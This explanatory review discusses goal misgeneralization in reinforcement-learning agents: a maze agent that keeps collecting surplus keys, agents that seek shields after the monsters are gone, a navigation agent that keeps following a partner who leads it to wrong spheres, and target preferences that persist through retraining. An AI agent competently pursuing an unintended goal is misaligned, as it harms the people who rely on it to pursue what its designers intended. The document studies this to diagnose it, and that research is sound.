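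Agents trained with different seeds made opposite choices between a green line and a yellow gem, although they had the same reward, the same kind of network and the same kind of levels. This is evidence that training does not fix the preference. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They found that such models can behave very differently on other data, even if only the seed differs. They treat disagreement between models as the sign of underspecification, because a fault built into the training data should affect all the models in the same way. By this standard, the original test was misleading. Nearly all the agents preferred the gem to the red line, which made the preference look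 like a fixed product of training, and the differences appeared only when the line was green.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation used for training. "Reach the line" and "reach whatever is bright in the red channel" meet this condition if every training maze contains one yellow line on a black background. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training could produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, if the two goals diverge enough outside training.

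The proof does not show how likely this is, or that real agents stick to one wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues count an agent as misgeneralizing only if its behaviour is optimal for a single alternative goal across all the new situations being considered. Their definition therefore assumes a kind of persistence that researchers have to establish by experiment.

The two claims also require different experiments. Researchers need many seeds to find out what a training procedure tends to produce. Whether one agent keeps its end is a question about that agent, so they need to test it in many different ways. Retraining it would not help, because a second run that produced an agent that prefers lines would not show that the first agent's preference for gems was unstable.

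Ramanauskas and Şimşek asked whether similar outliers exist in the most advanced AI models, but considered it infeasible to train enough copies to find out. The closest evidence comes from much smaller language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten random seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely consistent between seeds, and only two runs stood out, both of which had sudden spikes in training error. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Similar averages can therefore hide many differences between models, though these are differences in answers rather than ends, and some probably come from guessing at questions the models could not answer.

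## Keys and shields collected after they stop being useful

In two further experiments, agents collected keys to open chests and shields to protect against monsters. These objects earned no reward themselves and were only a means to it. When researchers changed the situation so that more keys or shields would no longer help, the agents kept collecting them.

An agent that collects keys only to open chests should stop collecting them once it has enough, so a change in its behaviour would suggest that its end had stayed the same. In the earlier experiments, an agent seemed to have kept its end if it kept heading for the same thing, but that inference can fail here. If the agent goes on collecting keys, they may have become an end for it, or it may just have a habit of collecting them.

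### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted a maze game called Heist, following an idea they credit to Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up a key whenever it walks onto one, but receives no reward for doing so. If it walks onto a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Each key can open only one chest. With five keys and ten chests, an agent can use every key, but with ten keys and five chests, it can use only five and the other five have no use.

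In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, while chests stayed closed. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests and were correlated with reward in training.

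"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" does not count surplus keys or the episodes in which the agent got stuck pursuing the keys displayed in its inventory. It reports that the agent earned much less in the test levels than in training, but surplus keys alone need not cause this, because collecting them delays the reward for a chest without removing it. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a delay of 100 steps lowers the value of a chest by only about 10%. A large drop therefore suggests that the agent left chests unopened, unless the test levels offered less reward in the first place.

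The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids that uncertainty. Their levels had either three keys and ten chests or ten keys and three chests, so the mouse could open at most three chests in either kind. An episode ended when the mouse had opened as many chests as possible, or after 128 steps. Agents that had rarely trained on key-rich levels earned less reward there and carried more keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat holding more than three keys as a sign of over-collecting, because key-rich levels have only three chests.

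However, the number of keys carried also rises if the mouse has trouble finding the few chests and so doesn't spend its keys. The mouse also picks up some keys by accident. About 127 of the 169 squares in these mazes are open, so a path that covered 40 of them would cross about three of the ten keys even if the mouse ignored keys. A more informative measure would be how often a mouse with enough keys passes a nearby chest to fetch another key.

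### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built a game called Monster Gridworld, a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when it collides with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses the shield instead of a point, and the monster is destroyed. If it has no shield, the monster survives and can attack again. In one published run, an agent without shields lost four points in three steps. The agent can carry up to ten shields. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while there are monsters and mainly apples afterwards.

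Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length, they did ten training runs of at least 3 billion steps each. They discarded the best and worst runs and tested each of the eight remaining agents on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept seeking out shields, and they collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both groups collected shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random.

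The 25-step agents could in principle have learned the difference, because they received a reward for every apple and none for shields. But preferring shields was right in nearly every situation they met, so they had little to gain from learning when to stop.

Late in a test episode, more is new to these agents than the absence of monsters. Their networks include an LSTM, a memory component, which after step 25 has been running for longer than it ever did in training. The agents may also be carrying more shields than they ever had before. A simple control would be to start a fresh episode without monsters. If the 25-step agents still preferred shields, neither the length of the episode nor the number of shields they carry could be the reason.

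### A habit in psychology, a goal in alignment research

Psychologists and alignment researchers draw nearly opposite conclusions from behaviour that continues after it stops being useful. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, a psychologist would usually call the pressing a habit, whereas alignment researchers say that an agent that keeps collecting useless keys is pursuing the wrong goal.

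The psychologist and the alignment researcher ask different questions because only the psychologist already knows what the subject was working for. The psychologist asks whether the rat's lever pressing still depends on that reward. The alignment researcher looks for a goal that would make sense of the agent's behaviour, and fetching every key in a maze makes sense for an agent that wants keys.

Both inferences have a weak point. A psychologist who infers habit from a devaluation test has to assume that the animal has no other reason to keep pressing the lever. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues list several such reasons in people. For example, a participant who has eaten enough of a snack may still want to earn more for later, or may believe that collecting more counts as doing well in the experiment. This behaviour is goal-directed but would count as habit in a devaluation test. The researchers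 also found that apparent habits were more likely among participants who had misunderstood the instructions about which outcome had lost its value.

Long practice alone could produce the agent's skill, as in the cheese mazes, and the agent could then reach every key without regard to what the keys are for. To infer a goal from this skill, the alignment researcher has to assume that skilled behaviour needs a goal behind it.

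The human misunderstandings suggest a further possibility for the key agent. It may still have opened chests as its end and overestimate how much another key will help. In training, one more key always meant one more chest. There are thus at least three explanations for the surplus keys:

- Collecting keys has become an end in itself.
- The sight of a key triggers a learned response.
- The agent collects keys in order to open chests, and is wrong about how many it needs.

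Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent whose only end was to hold as many keys as possible would avoid chests. These agents open chests, so if keys are an end for them, what matters to them must be picking keys up rather than having them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues discuss a proxy reward that gives 1 − η for each key collected and η for each chest opened, where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, the best total in a training level with three keys and ten chests is 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 3, which the agent gets by collecting all three keys and opening three chests. The real reward calls for the same three keys and three chests, although the best order may differ. In a test level with ten keys and three chests, opening every chest with only three keys collected also gives 3, but collecting the other seven keys raises the total to 8.6. One unchanging preference can therefore explain the agent's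 behaviour in both training and the test. A habit of going to keys first and chests second explains it equally well.

### What changes in the test

The comparison with devaluation is also inexact, because the test levels don't make anything less valuable. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of how the brain makes decisions, gives two ways to identify goal-directed behaviour. The animal may respond to a change in the link between its action and the outcome, or to a change in its motivation that alters how much it values the outcome.

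The Keys and Chests test is more like contingency degradation, which weakens the link between an action and its outcome, than devaluation, which tests the response to a change in the outcome's worth. An opened chest is worth as much in the test as in training, but another key may no longer lead to another opened chest. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* treats contingency degradation as a separate test of habit and reports that overtrained rats and people seem insensitive to both procedures, while moderately trained rats adapt to the new arrangement with little difficulty.

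Those rats could learn from experience that the arrangement had changed, but an agent with frozen weights can't, so it has to work out from the image that there are now more keys than chests. It never had to compare the two numbers in training, because keys were always in short supply. It may therefore keep collecting keys because it cannot make the comparison, rather than because it makes the comparison and collects them regardless.

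Shields also stop being useful once the agent has one for each remaining monster, since five monsters can use up only five shields. The agent's input includes both numbers, but an agent that has seen only short episodes full of monsters has had little reason to use them.

A true devaluation would have to make the keys themselves bad, which is easy in some simulations. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a rat that has to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, much like fetching a key and then opening a chest. It devalues the food by changing its reward from 1 to −1, and the model's goal-directed process can use the new value. The key agent has no separate record of what a key is worth that researchers could edit, and it does not observe its reward. An agent that receives its past rewards as an input, like the one that follows a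 misleading partner, could at least detect such a change.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a devaluation experiment for a trained machine. One copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenters then either set the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase or, if the agent understands language, tell it that the outcome is now worthless. They test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with long training keeps responding, and it has retained what it learned about which response earns which outcome, this points to a habit that has grown with repetition.

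A version of this for the key agent might start episodes with the mouse beside a key and penalise it for picking the key up. After this training, researchers would freeze the weights and test whether the mouse still crossed the maze to reach distant keys. If it did not, it might have combined its knowledge of the route with the key's new value. But training changes weights that the network uses in many situations, so the penalty's effect could also have spread to distant keys because the images are similar. A second copy, penalised equally often for touching a neutral object, would show how much of the change came from penalties in general, but it would not rule out this spread.

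Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour to reveal little about whether an agent is pursuing a goal or responding to a cue, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. They put more weight on switching off the agent's internal pathway from cue to response, but note that this requires researchers to distinguish that pathway from the goal-directed one. Nobody has identified either pathway in the key-collecting agent.

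### The keys in the inventory

The best evidence that the agent is responding to a visual cue is that it sometimes pursues the keys shown in its inventory display, which it already has. An agent that collected keys to open chests would use those keys, and an agent that wanted as many keys as possible would have no reason to return to them. An agent that approaches anything that looks like a key would head for the display.

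Training would rarely have corrected this error, because keys were scarce and the agent could soon use them, so the display seldom held many at once. In the test levels, the display can fill with pictures of keys as the number of real keys left in the maze falls.

The agent might still have keys as an end and mistake the pictures for keys in the maze. A person with that end would give up after a few failed attempts. But this agent has no memory, so when it gets stuck near the corner, it receives almost the same image at every step and can't register that it has already tried. We therefore can't tell from its staying there for the rest of the episode whether it is acting out of habit or pursuing what it mistakes for keys.

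If the display were moved to another corner and the agent followed the pictures there, that would confirm that they attract it. Replacing the pictures with a number would show how much of the agent's poor performance they cause.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version provides something like the second test. Their agents receive a stack of grids instead of a picture, with one grid for the keys in the maze and another for the inventory, so a carried key doesn't look like a key on the floor. These agents still appeared to collect surplus keys, so confusion about the inventory can't fully explain the behavior. The over-collection may be a side effect of whatever draws the agents to keys in general.

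### An agent between two goals

Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that would all have worked in 25-step training, from preferring shields to apples only while there are monsters, as the designers intended, to always preferring shields. They place the 25-step agents in the middle of this range. These agents collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but they switched to apples less fully than the 200-step agents did.

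This suggests a graded disposition, in which the agent is attracted to shields even without monsters, but more strongly when monsters are present. If so, a good description of the agent would state how strongly it favours shields in each situation, rather than just "it wants shields" or "it wants apples and safety". The mouse's choice between cheese and corner similarly depended on the layout of the maze.

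But the published curves are averages over eight agents, so an intermediate value could hide a split in which half of the agents always preferred shields and the other half switched to apples as intended. Such a split is plausible, since agents that differed only in their random seed made opposite choices between a gem and a line. Discarding the best and worst runs also removes the agents most likely to reveal it. Some test episodes may also still have had monsters, which would have made it sensible to keep collecting shields. Separate counts for each agent, from grids without monsters, would show whether individual agents' preferences are graded.

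Even the agents that behaved as intended may not have been collecting shields as a means to safety. The 100-step agents could have learned two habits, "go to shields if there are monsters" and "go to apples if there are none". To check, researchers could give such an agent five shields and leave one monster in the grid. If the agent collects shields for protection, it should turn to apples because it already has more than enough shields, whereas the two habits should lead it to keep fetching shields until the monster is gone.

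### Levels that would separate the explanations

A useful first test of the key agent needs no new training. Researchers could keep the number of keys at ten, vary the number of chests from none to ten, and count the keys the agent goes out of its way to collect. If it collects keys to open chests, the count should rise with the number of chests, even if the agent overestimates how many keys it needs. If it collects keys as an end or out of habit, the number of chests should make little difference.

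An experiment can tell whether collecting keys is an end or a habit only if getting the keys requires a method the agent has never used for that purpose. Suppose that during training some chests are behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a switch elsewhere in the maze, but keys are always in the open. In the test, the surplus keys are behind the gate.

| Test | Collecting keys is an end | Keys trigger a habit | Keys are a means, but the agent overestimates how many it needs |
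|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer chests, same number of keys | Collects as many keys as before | Collects as many keys as before | Collects fewer keys |
| Surplus keys behind the gate | Uses the switch | Goes up to the gate and gets stuck, or turns to other objects | Uses the switch while chests remain |

The gate test is fair only if the agent reliably uses the switch to reach chests in new mazes. Otherwise, a failure to use it for keys could be due to a lack of skill. A success would be less ambiguous, because training never rewarded the agent for using the switch to get a key. The agent might still have learned to step on every switch, so researchers should check that it ignores the switch in levels with nothing behind the gate.

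A different question is whether the agent would accept a penalty to reach a key. During training it could learn that certain floor tiles carry penalties, and in the test those tiles could surround some of the keys. An agent with keys as an end might cross tiles with small penalties and avoid those with large ones, but so might an agent with two competing habits, one of approaching keys and one of avoiding tiles. Penalties are more useful for comparing keys that the agent needs with keys that it doesn't. If it accepts a higher penalty for a key when it has none than when it already has enough for every chest, its behaviour must be at least partly sensitive to what the keys are for.

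Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues report such tests. Their results show that agents can keep collecting objects after those objects stop helping them get reward. All three explanations are compatible with these results, and only the inventory error favours one of them, that the agent is responding to a visual cue.

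## The agent that follows a misleading partner

The key-collecting agents had no memory and could not observe their reward, so they could not detect that their strategy had stopped working. A navigation agent from DeepMind has a memory and receives its past rewards as an input. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained it to learn a route by watching a partner. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that goes the wrong way, it followed that partner too. Researchers designed most of the other experiments to produce goal misgeneralization, but Bhoopchand and colleagues trained this agent for a different purpose.

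### A task with a hidden order

The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with bumps, obstacles and several large coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a certain order, which changes every episode and which it cannot see. It gets +1 for whichever sphere it enters first and +1 for each correct sphere after that. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses a point and the sequence restarts as if that sphere were the first. The reverse order is also correct.

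With n spheres, the chance of picking a correct order at random is 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres. In training, the agent usually doesn't have to guess, because a scripted partner visits the spheres in a correct order. The agent earns reward only for its own visits, not for staying near the partner.

### How the agent learned to follow and remember

The network includes an LSTM, the memory component that some of the earlier agents also had. The partner disappears and reappears at random during an episode, so an agent that remembers the order can keep earning reward while it is alone. An auxiliary loss, a training target besides reward, makes the network predict where the partner is relative to the agent.

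Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) removed these features one at a time in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the paper. Without the memory or the auxiliary loss, the agent scored nothing. An agent whose partner never left learned to follow but could not continue alone. An agent trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, the full method took the agent through four phases. It first explored with little success, then learned to follow the partner, and then learned to remember the order after the partner had left. In the last phase, it found the correct order without a partner by trying out spheres, and then kept to it.

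The agent that Shah and colleagues tested did not reach this last phase, because its training was set up to prevent it. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from its partner with the formula

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the partner's score and the other terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout (A_full), for the first half of the episode (A_half) or not at all (A_solo). An agent that can only follow gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly gets 1, and one that does equally well alone gets 0. The training procedure made the worlds harder when this figure rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. It therefore kept the agent dependent on its partner.

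### A partner that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent in worlds 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. They paired it with three kinds of partner: the usual expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, and the partner stayed for the whole episode.

The agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it. It also followed the anti-expert, and kept following as it lost points. Its final score was far below the 0 or 1 that moving at random or doing nothing would usually have earned.

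The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023) indicates how much the agent could lose. In flat worlds of the same size, a bot that went round five spheres in the correct order scored 23.5 on average. An agent that entered as many spheres in a consistently wrong order would score about −21.5. Obstacles would probably make it enter fewer spheres and lose less.

The agent had more than enough information to do better. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert goes from A to C, then to E, then to B. The agent follows, gets +1 for A and loses a point at each of the other three. These penalties mean C is next to neither A nor E, so its neighbours must be B and D. E is next to neither C nor B, so its neighbours must be A and D. Only the correct order fits, so an agent that could reason about the rules would know it after three penalties.

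This agent probably could not have found the correct order by itself. In an episode that Bhoopchand and colleagues plot, it failed to solve the task without a partner, and its training had never required it to do so. Its failure to switch to the correct order may therefore be partly a lack of skill. But a lack of skill doesn't explain why it kept entering spheres at all, since standing still would have stopped the losses.

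Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so they count the result as a failure of capability rather than of goal. The comparison shows that the anti-expert left the agent's navigation intact, but not why the agent follows, because an agent that cannot find its way would get stuck whatever its end was.

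### One order per episode, one tendency for every partner

Two things persist in this agent for different lengths of time. The first is the order it has seen. In one test the partner left after 900 steps, and the agent kept scoring well for several more stretches of 900 steps, although each training episode had lasted only 1,800 steps. The agent got this order from the partner. Each task has two correct directions, and in 1,000 trials every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown. This memory is useful only until the episode ends, because the next episode has a new order.

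The tendency to follow lasts much longer. It is stored in the frozen weights, so the agent has it in every episode and with every partner. The agent trained only with scripted experts, yet it also followed recordings of a human player, bots with random noise in their movements, and the anti-expert.

Bhoopchand and colleagues plot an episode in which the agent's memory of the correct route conflicts with its tendency to follow its partner. The partner took the correct route for 900 steps, half the episode, and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed, although it had already earned reward for the correct route. In another episode, the partner showed a wrong route from the start and left halfway through, and the agent repeated the wrong route alone. These are single episodes, and the papers do not report how often the agent does either.

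### Why the agent follows

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), Shah, Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent competently pursues the goal "follow the red agent", meaning the partner. The longer paper gives the misgeneralized goal as "imitate demonstration". Both descriptions fit while the partner is present. After the partner leaves, the agent has nobody to follow but can still imitate what it saw.

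If staying with the partner were the agent's only end, it would have no reason to keep visiting spheres after the partner left. Following could still be one of its ends, which it pursues when it can. That would explain why it accepts the penalties and why it left a correct order to go with its partner. In ordinary episodes, the partner has just shown the agent a usable route, so the agent rarely has to find a detour to follow it. To test whether following is an end, researchers could close a gap after the partner passes through it. If following is an end, the agent should look for another way round.

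Alternatively, the agent may have learned to follow as a way of finding the order. Following was rewarded in training because it revealed the order, and the agent still uses what it learned after the partner has gone. But an agent that followed only to find the order should rely on a partner less once it knows the order, and should doubt the partner when the penalties begin.

The agent might instead trust partners too much. Suppose it starts out believing there is a one-in-a-million chance that a partner is bad, and it expects a penalty at one sphere in 20 with a good partner and at every sphere with a bad one. Each penalty then multiplies the odds of a bad partner by 20, so five penalties in a row raise them to about 3 to 1. Even a very trusting agent would change its mind quickly if it weighed the evidence this way.

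The agent may never have learned to check whether its partner was reliable. Bhoopchand and colleagues varied the partner's speed and how often it disappeared, but the agent met only near-perfect experts. A policy that treated the partner as infallible could therefore do as well in training as one that checked. A penalty usually meant that the agent had strayed from the order its partner was following, so the best response was often to follow more closely.

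The third possibility is that the agent only responds to the partner's presence. It goes where the partner goes if it detects one, and otherwise replays what it has in memory. This fits all the plotted episodes, including the one in which the agent repeated a wrong route alone. In a devaluation test, carrying on despite a loss the agent can observe would also count as a sign of habit. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the network's memory whose activity clearly indicates whether a partner is there. The agent would need that information to respond in this way, but it would also need it if following were an end or a means.

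Later work suggests that more varied partners would weaken the tendency. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents alongside demonstrators that sometimes made mistakes and were visible less and less often over an episode. When the task was to guess a hidden sequence of digits, the agents eventually outperformed their demonstrators. They did worse if the demonstrators had been too accurate, which Cook and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on copying. However, the paper does not report a test with a partner that was always wrong.

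### A path or an order

Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the agent memorised a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. To find out, they suggest moving the spheres when the partner leaves, while keeping the order the same.

Their existing results give only hints. The agent could still learn and recall the correct route when up to 30% of the partner's movement was noise, so it does not need a clean path to copy. But the spheres are 6 metres wide in a world 32 metres across, so a rough memory of the path would still lead through them. Another unit in the network's memory becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the visit earns reward. The network therefore registers visits to spheres, but this does not show that it stores their order.

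The proposed test would be more informative with a second version, in which the partner demonstrates a wrong order before it leaves:

| Why the agent follows | Spheres move after a correct demonstration | Spheres move after a wrong demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with the partner is its only end | Searches for the partner or wanders | Searches for the partner or wanders |
| Following is a way of finding the correct order | Visits the spheres correctly in their new places | Abandons the order after some penalties |
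| It responds to the partner's presence, then replays a path | Goes to where the spheres used to be | Goes to where the spheres used to be |
| It responds to the partner's presence, then replays a sequence of colours | Visits the spheres correctly in their new places | Repeats the wrong order in the new places |

If the agent went to the old places, that would be good evidence that it had memorised a path. If it found the spheres in their new places, it would have to remember something more abstract, but this could still be a habit, because a chain of learned responses such as "after yellow, go to purple" works wherever the spheres are. The wrong demonstration would show whether the agent follows such a chain or searches for the correct order, provided it can search. An agent that cannot search might at least stop entering spheres.

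The agent might also fail simply because spheres had never moved during an episode before. Moving only one sphere, by more than its own width, would be a milder change. An agent replaying a path should then miss that sphere and still reach the other four.

No one seems to have run the test. The journal version, published in November 2023, repeats the admission and the proposal. Cook and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, built a related task with a hidden sequence of goals, but when their agents learn the sequence within an episode, the goals don't move. In another version, the sequence stays the same throughout training while the goals move between episodes, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one path. But that agent has all of training to store the sequence in its weights, whereas the DeepMind agent has to learn an order from one demonstration and hold it in memory.

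## Targets that survive a second round of training

Almost all the agents described so far had frozen weights when they were tested in new environments. Such tests show how a trained network behaves in an unfamiliar environment, but not whether its target survives further training that rewards something else. Brown and Young tested this by training agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, retraining copies of them to reach another, and then measuring which objects each agent preferred.

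### One target, then another

The 12 possible targets combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Each cell of the eight-by-eight maze was a wall with probability 0.2, and the agent and its target started in random open cells. The reward was not tied to any direction or location, so a habit of moving one way would not have helped.

Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps, using PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps, each on a different red or black object. They left out blue targets in this second round because red and blue each use a single colour channel, so the results for blue would largely have repeated those for red. Together with the 12 originals, this gave 108 agents. The first and second targets had nothing in common for 48 of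 the 96 retrained agents, shared a colour or a shape for 40, and were the same object for eight. Another 190 agents had a distractor, an extra object that earned no reward, in at least part of their training, for a total of 298 agents.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

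### One score for each object

Training says nothing about how an agent should choose between two objects it was never rewarded for. It could have wandered about, or preferred a ring to a plus, a plus to a diamond and a diamond to a ring. To find out whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each object gets one score V for each agent, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference:

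P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Reaching neither object counts as another option with a score of zero, so an agent usually leaves alone any object with a negative score.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart. Each agent therefore has a fairly stable ranking of objects, including objects it never saw in training.

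The ranking does not show whether the objects are ends for the agent or only cues it has learned to approach. Four fifths of the cells are open, so the mazes seldom require the long detours that could distinguish between these possibilities. When Brown and Young write that an agent "values" a feature, we can safely take this to mean only that the feature attracts the agent.

Something inside the network may correspond to such a score. A study of another maze-running network, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that the same channels were active whichever object lay at the end of the maze, but at a different strength for each object. Brown and Young did not look for such a signal in their agents.

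### What the first target leaves behind

Brown and Young found that an agent's first target made a large difference to its final preferences, so retraining did not simply replace one target with another. They trained one agent on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Afterwards it was drawn to crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross did not have.

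To check that this was general, they averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given feature. They then compared agents whose first target had that feature, but whose second did not, with agents trained the same way except that another feature replaced it. For instance, they measured the persistence of blue by comparing the score for blue in an agent that started with a blue diamond with the score for blue in agents that started with a red or black diamond. Features from the first target scored much higher than in these controls, whether or not the two targets shared their other feature.

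When both targets shared a feature, the agent became more strongly drawn to it than if only the second target had it. Its attraction to the second target's other feature grew much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that first learned to reach a red object that wasn't a cross, and then trained on a red cross, was drawn more strongly to red but only weakly to crosses.

The order of training therefore matters when the targets share a feature. Crosses otherwise attracted agents more than any other shape or colour, but they often attracted them much less when the cross was the second target in training. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the targets shared no feature.

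The learning curves suggest why. Reward usually dropped when the target changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it did not drop at all, because the new target had a feature the agent already pursued. Such an agent could keep earning reward without learning anything about the new feature.

Retraining also widened the range of things the agents pursued. Most objects had negative scores, but less so for agents trained on a greater variety of features. The agents seem to have acquired the second target without losing the first.

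### A model with ten adjustable numbers

Brown and Young built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of its targets alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The model describes an object by a list φ, which has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for every other feature. The ten adjustable numbers form a second list, w. A table of fixed numbers called the saliency matrix, S, converts w into a value for each feature, and the object's value v is the sum over its features:

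v = φ · Sw

This value determines behaviour. If the object is the only one in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

Π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

With two objects, the chance of reaching each is proportional to its e^v, and the chance of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

In each simulated stage of training, the model adjusts w step by step to increase

J = Π + τh(Π), where h(Π) = −Π ln Π − (1 − Π) ln(1 − Π)

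The first term is the probability of success. The second is entropy multiplied by a weight, τ. Entropy is highest when the agent has a 50% chance of reaching the target. Without the entropy term, the target's value would keep growing for as long as training lasted.

To see where the growth stops, note that h changes with Π at the rate ln((1 − Π)/Π), which equals −v. J therefore changes with Π at the rate 1 − τv. Since Π in turn changes with v at the rate Π(1 − Π), we get

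dJ/dv = (1 − τv) Π (1 − Π)

This is zero when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's best-fitting τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and a probability of about 81% that the agent reaches its target.

Every step changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so the end result has a simple formula:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here v_old is the target's value when the stage began. Training projects w onto the nearest point where the target is worth 1/τ. The size of the change depends on the shortfall, 1/τ − v_old, so w changes little if the agent's earlier training already gave the new target most of the value it needs.

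The saliency matrix lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to the data, together with τ and a common starting value for w, for a total of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The product SSᵀ gives each feature a learning rate: 8.88 for crosses, about 6.1 for rings and plusses, 4.84 for blue, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamonds and only 1.59 for black, probably because the maze walls are black too. Shape thus usually counts for more than colour in these agents, unlike in those that chose the yellow gem. However, an agent trained on a red diamond still preferred red objects to diamonds.

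### Two sequences worked through

A simplified version shows how the model produces persistence. Suppose w starts at zero and S is the identity matrix, so all features learn equally fast and do not affect each other.

The first round of training uses a blue diamond, whose value has to rise from 0 to 1.43. Its two features share the increase equally, so blue and diamond each end at 0.72. The second round uses a red cross. Neither of its features has any value yet, so red and cross also rise to 0.72, while blue and diamond stay at 0.72.

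If the first target is a red diamond instead, red and diamond each rise to 0.72. The red cross then starts with a value of 0.72 because it is red. The second round of training adds only another 0.72, split equally between the cross's two features, so red rises to 1.07 and cross to 0.36.

| Feature | Red cross only | Blue diamond, then red cross | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
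| Cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

These steps reproduce all the main findings. Blue and diamond persist, the shared feature red gets stronger, and the new feature cross gains half as much as it would have otherwise. Reversing the order swaps the values of cross and diamond in the last column but leaves the previous column unchanged.

After training on the blue diamond and the red cross, the model assigns both a value of 1.43, so an agent that meets the two together should choose each equally often. The agent should be just as strongly drawn to a blue cross and a red diamond, which it has never seen. By this account, a separate attraction to each of the blue diamond's features persists, rather than the end of reaching the blue diamond.

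From the last column, the red diamond is now worth 1.07 + 0.72 = 1.79 and the red cross only 1.43. Strangely, an agent offered both should therefore choose the diamond, its old target, 54% of the time and the cross, which it has just trained on, 37% of the time. Brown and Young's fitted numbers give almost the same result, 55% and 36%. Their tests included this pair, but they report only averages over features. The result for the pair itself would be a good check on the model.

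According to the fitted numbers, retraining also weakens the old target slightly, because training on red or on crosses lowers the value of some other features. After the red cross stage, the blue diamond's value falls from 1.43 to about 1.17. An agent trained only on the red cross would value it at about −1.80. The predicted chance that the agent goes to a blue diamond that is alone in the maze is 76% with the earlier training and 14% without it.

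### Forgetting the first target, or only its place in the order

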